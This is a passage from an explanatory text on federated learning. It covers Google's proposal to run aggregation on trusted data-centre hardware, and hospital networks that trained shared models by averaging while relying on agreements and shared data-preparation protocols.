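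Google's later work is mainly about trust in the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner et al., 2024) proposes processing phones' encrypted contributions on trusted hardware in the data centre, which protects users from the operator, and publishing the software so that outsiders can verify how the contributions are used. In principle, the same hardware could apply a robust aggregation rule to individual updates without revealing them to anyone, which would ease the conflict between privacy and robustness. This would still require that the hardware's owner be unable to break into it, but clients would at least have no physical access to hardware in a data centre.

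### Hospitals

In hospital networks, the identity of each member is known. In 2021, Dayan and others trained a model at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. In 2022, Pati and others trained one at 71 sites on six continents to find the boundaries of a rare brain tumour, using scans from 6,314 patients. Institutions joined both projects by agreement, so nobody could register many fake hospitals. Both projects combined the models by averaging.

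In a group of 20 members, one faulty member is 5% of the clients, far more than the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones. These projects accept that risk because they trust their members' intentions, and they focus on data quality instead. In the tumour study, for example, sites prepared their scans with common software and marked the tumours according to a shared protocol. Such procedures can prevent mistakes like the clerk's swapped labels.

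The published hospital projects rely on contracts and on people who know the data. A hospital that produces strange results can expect a phone call before anyone discards its update. These arrangements also suit the study of a rare tumour, which needs as many different hospitals as possible, because they don't exclude a site for having unusual patients. Published descriptions may leave out some security measures, so the absence of a robust aggregation rule from these papers doesn't prove that no hospital network uses one.
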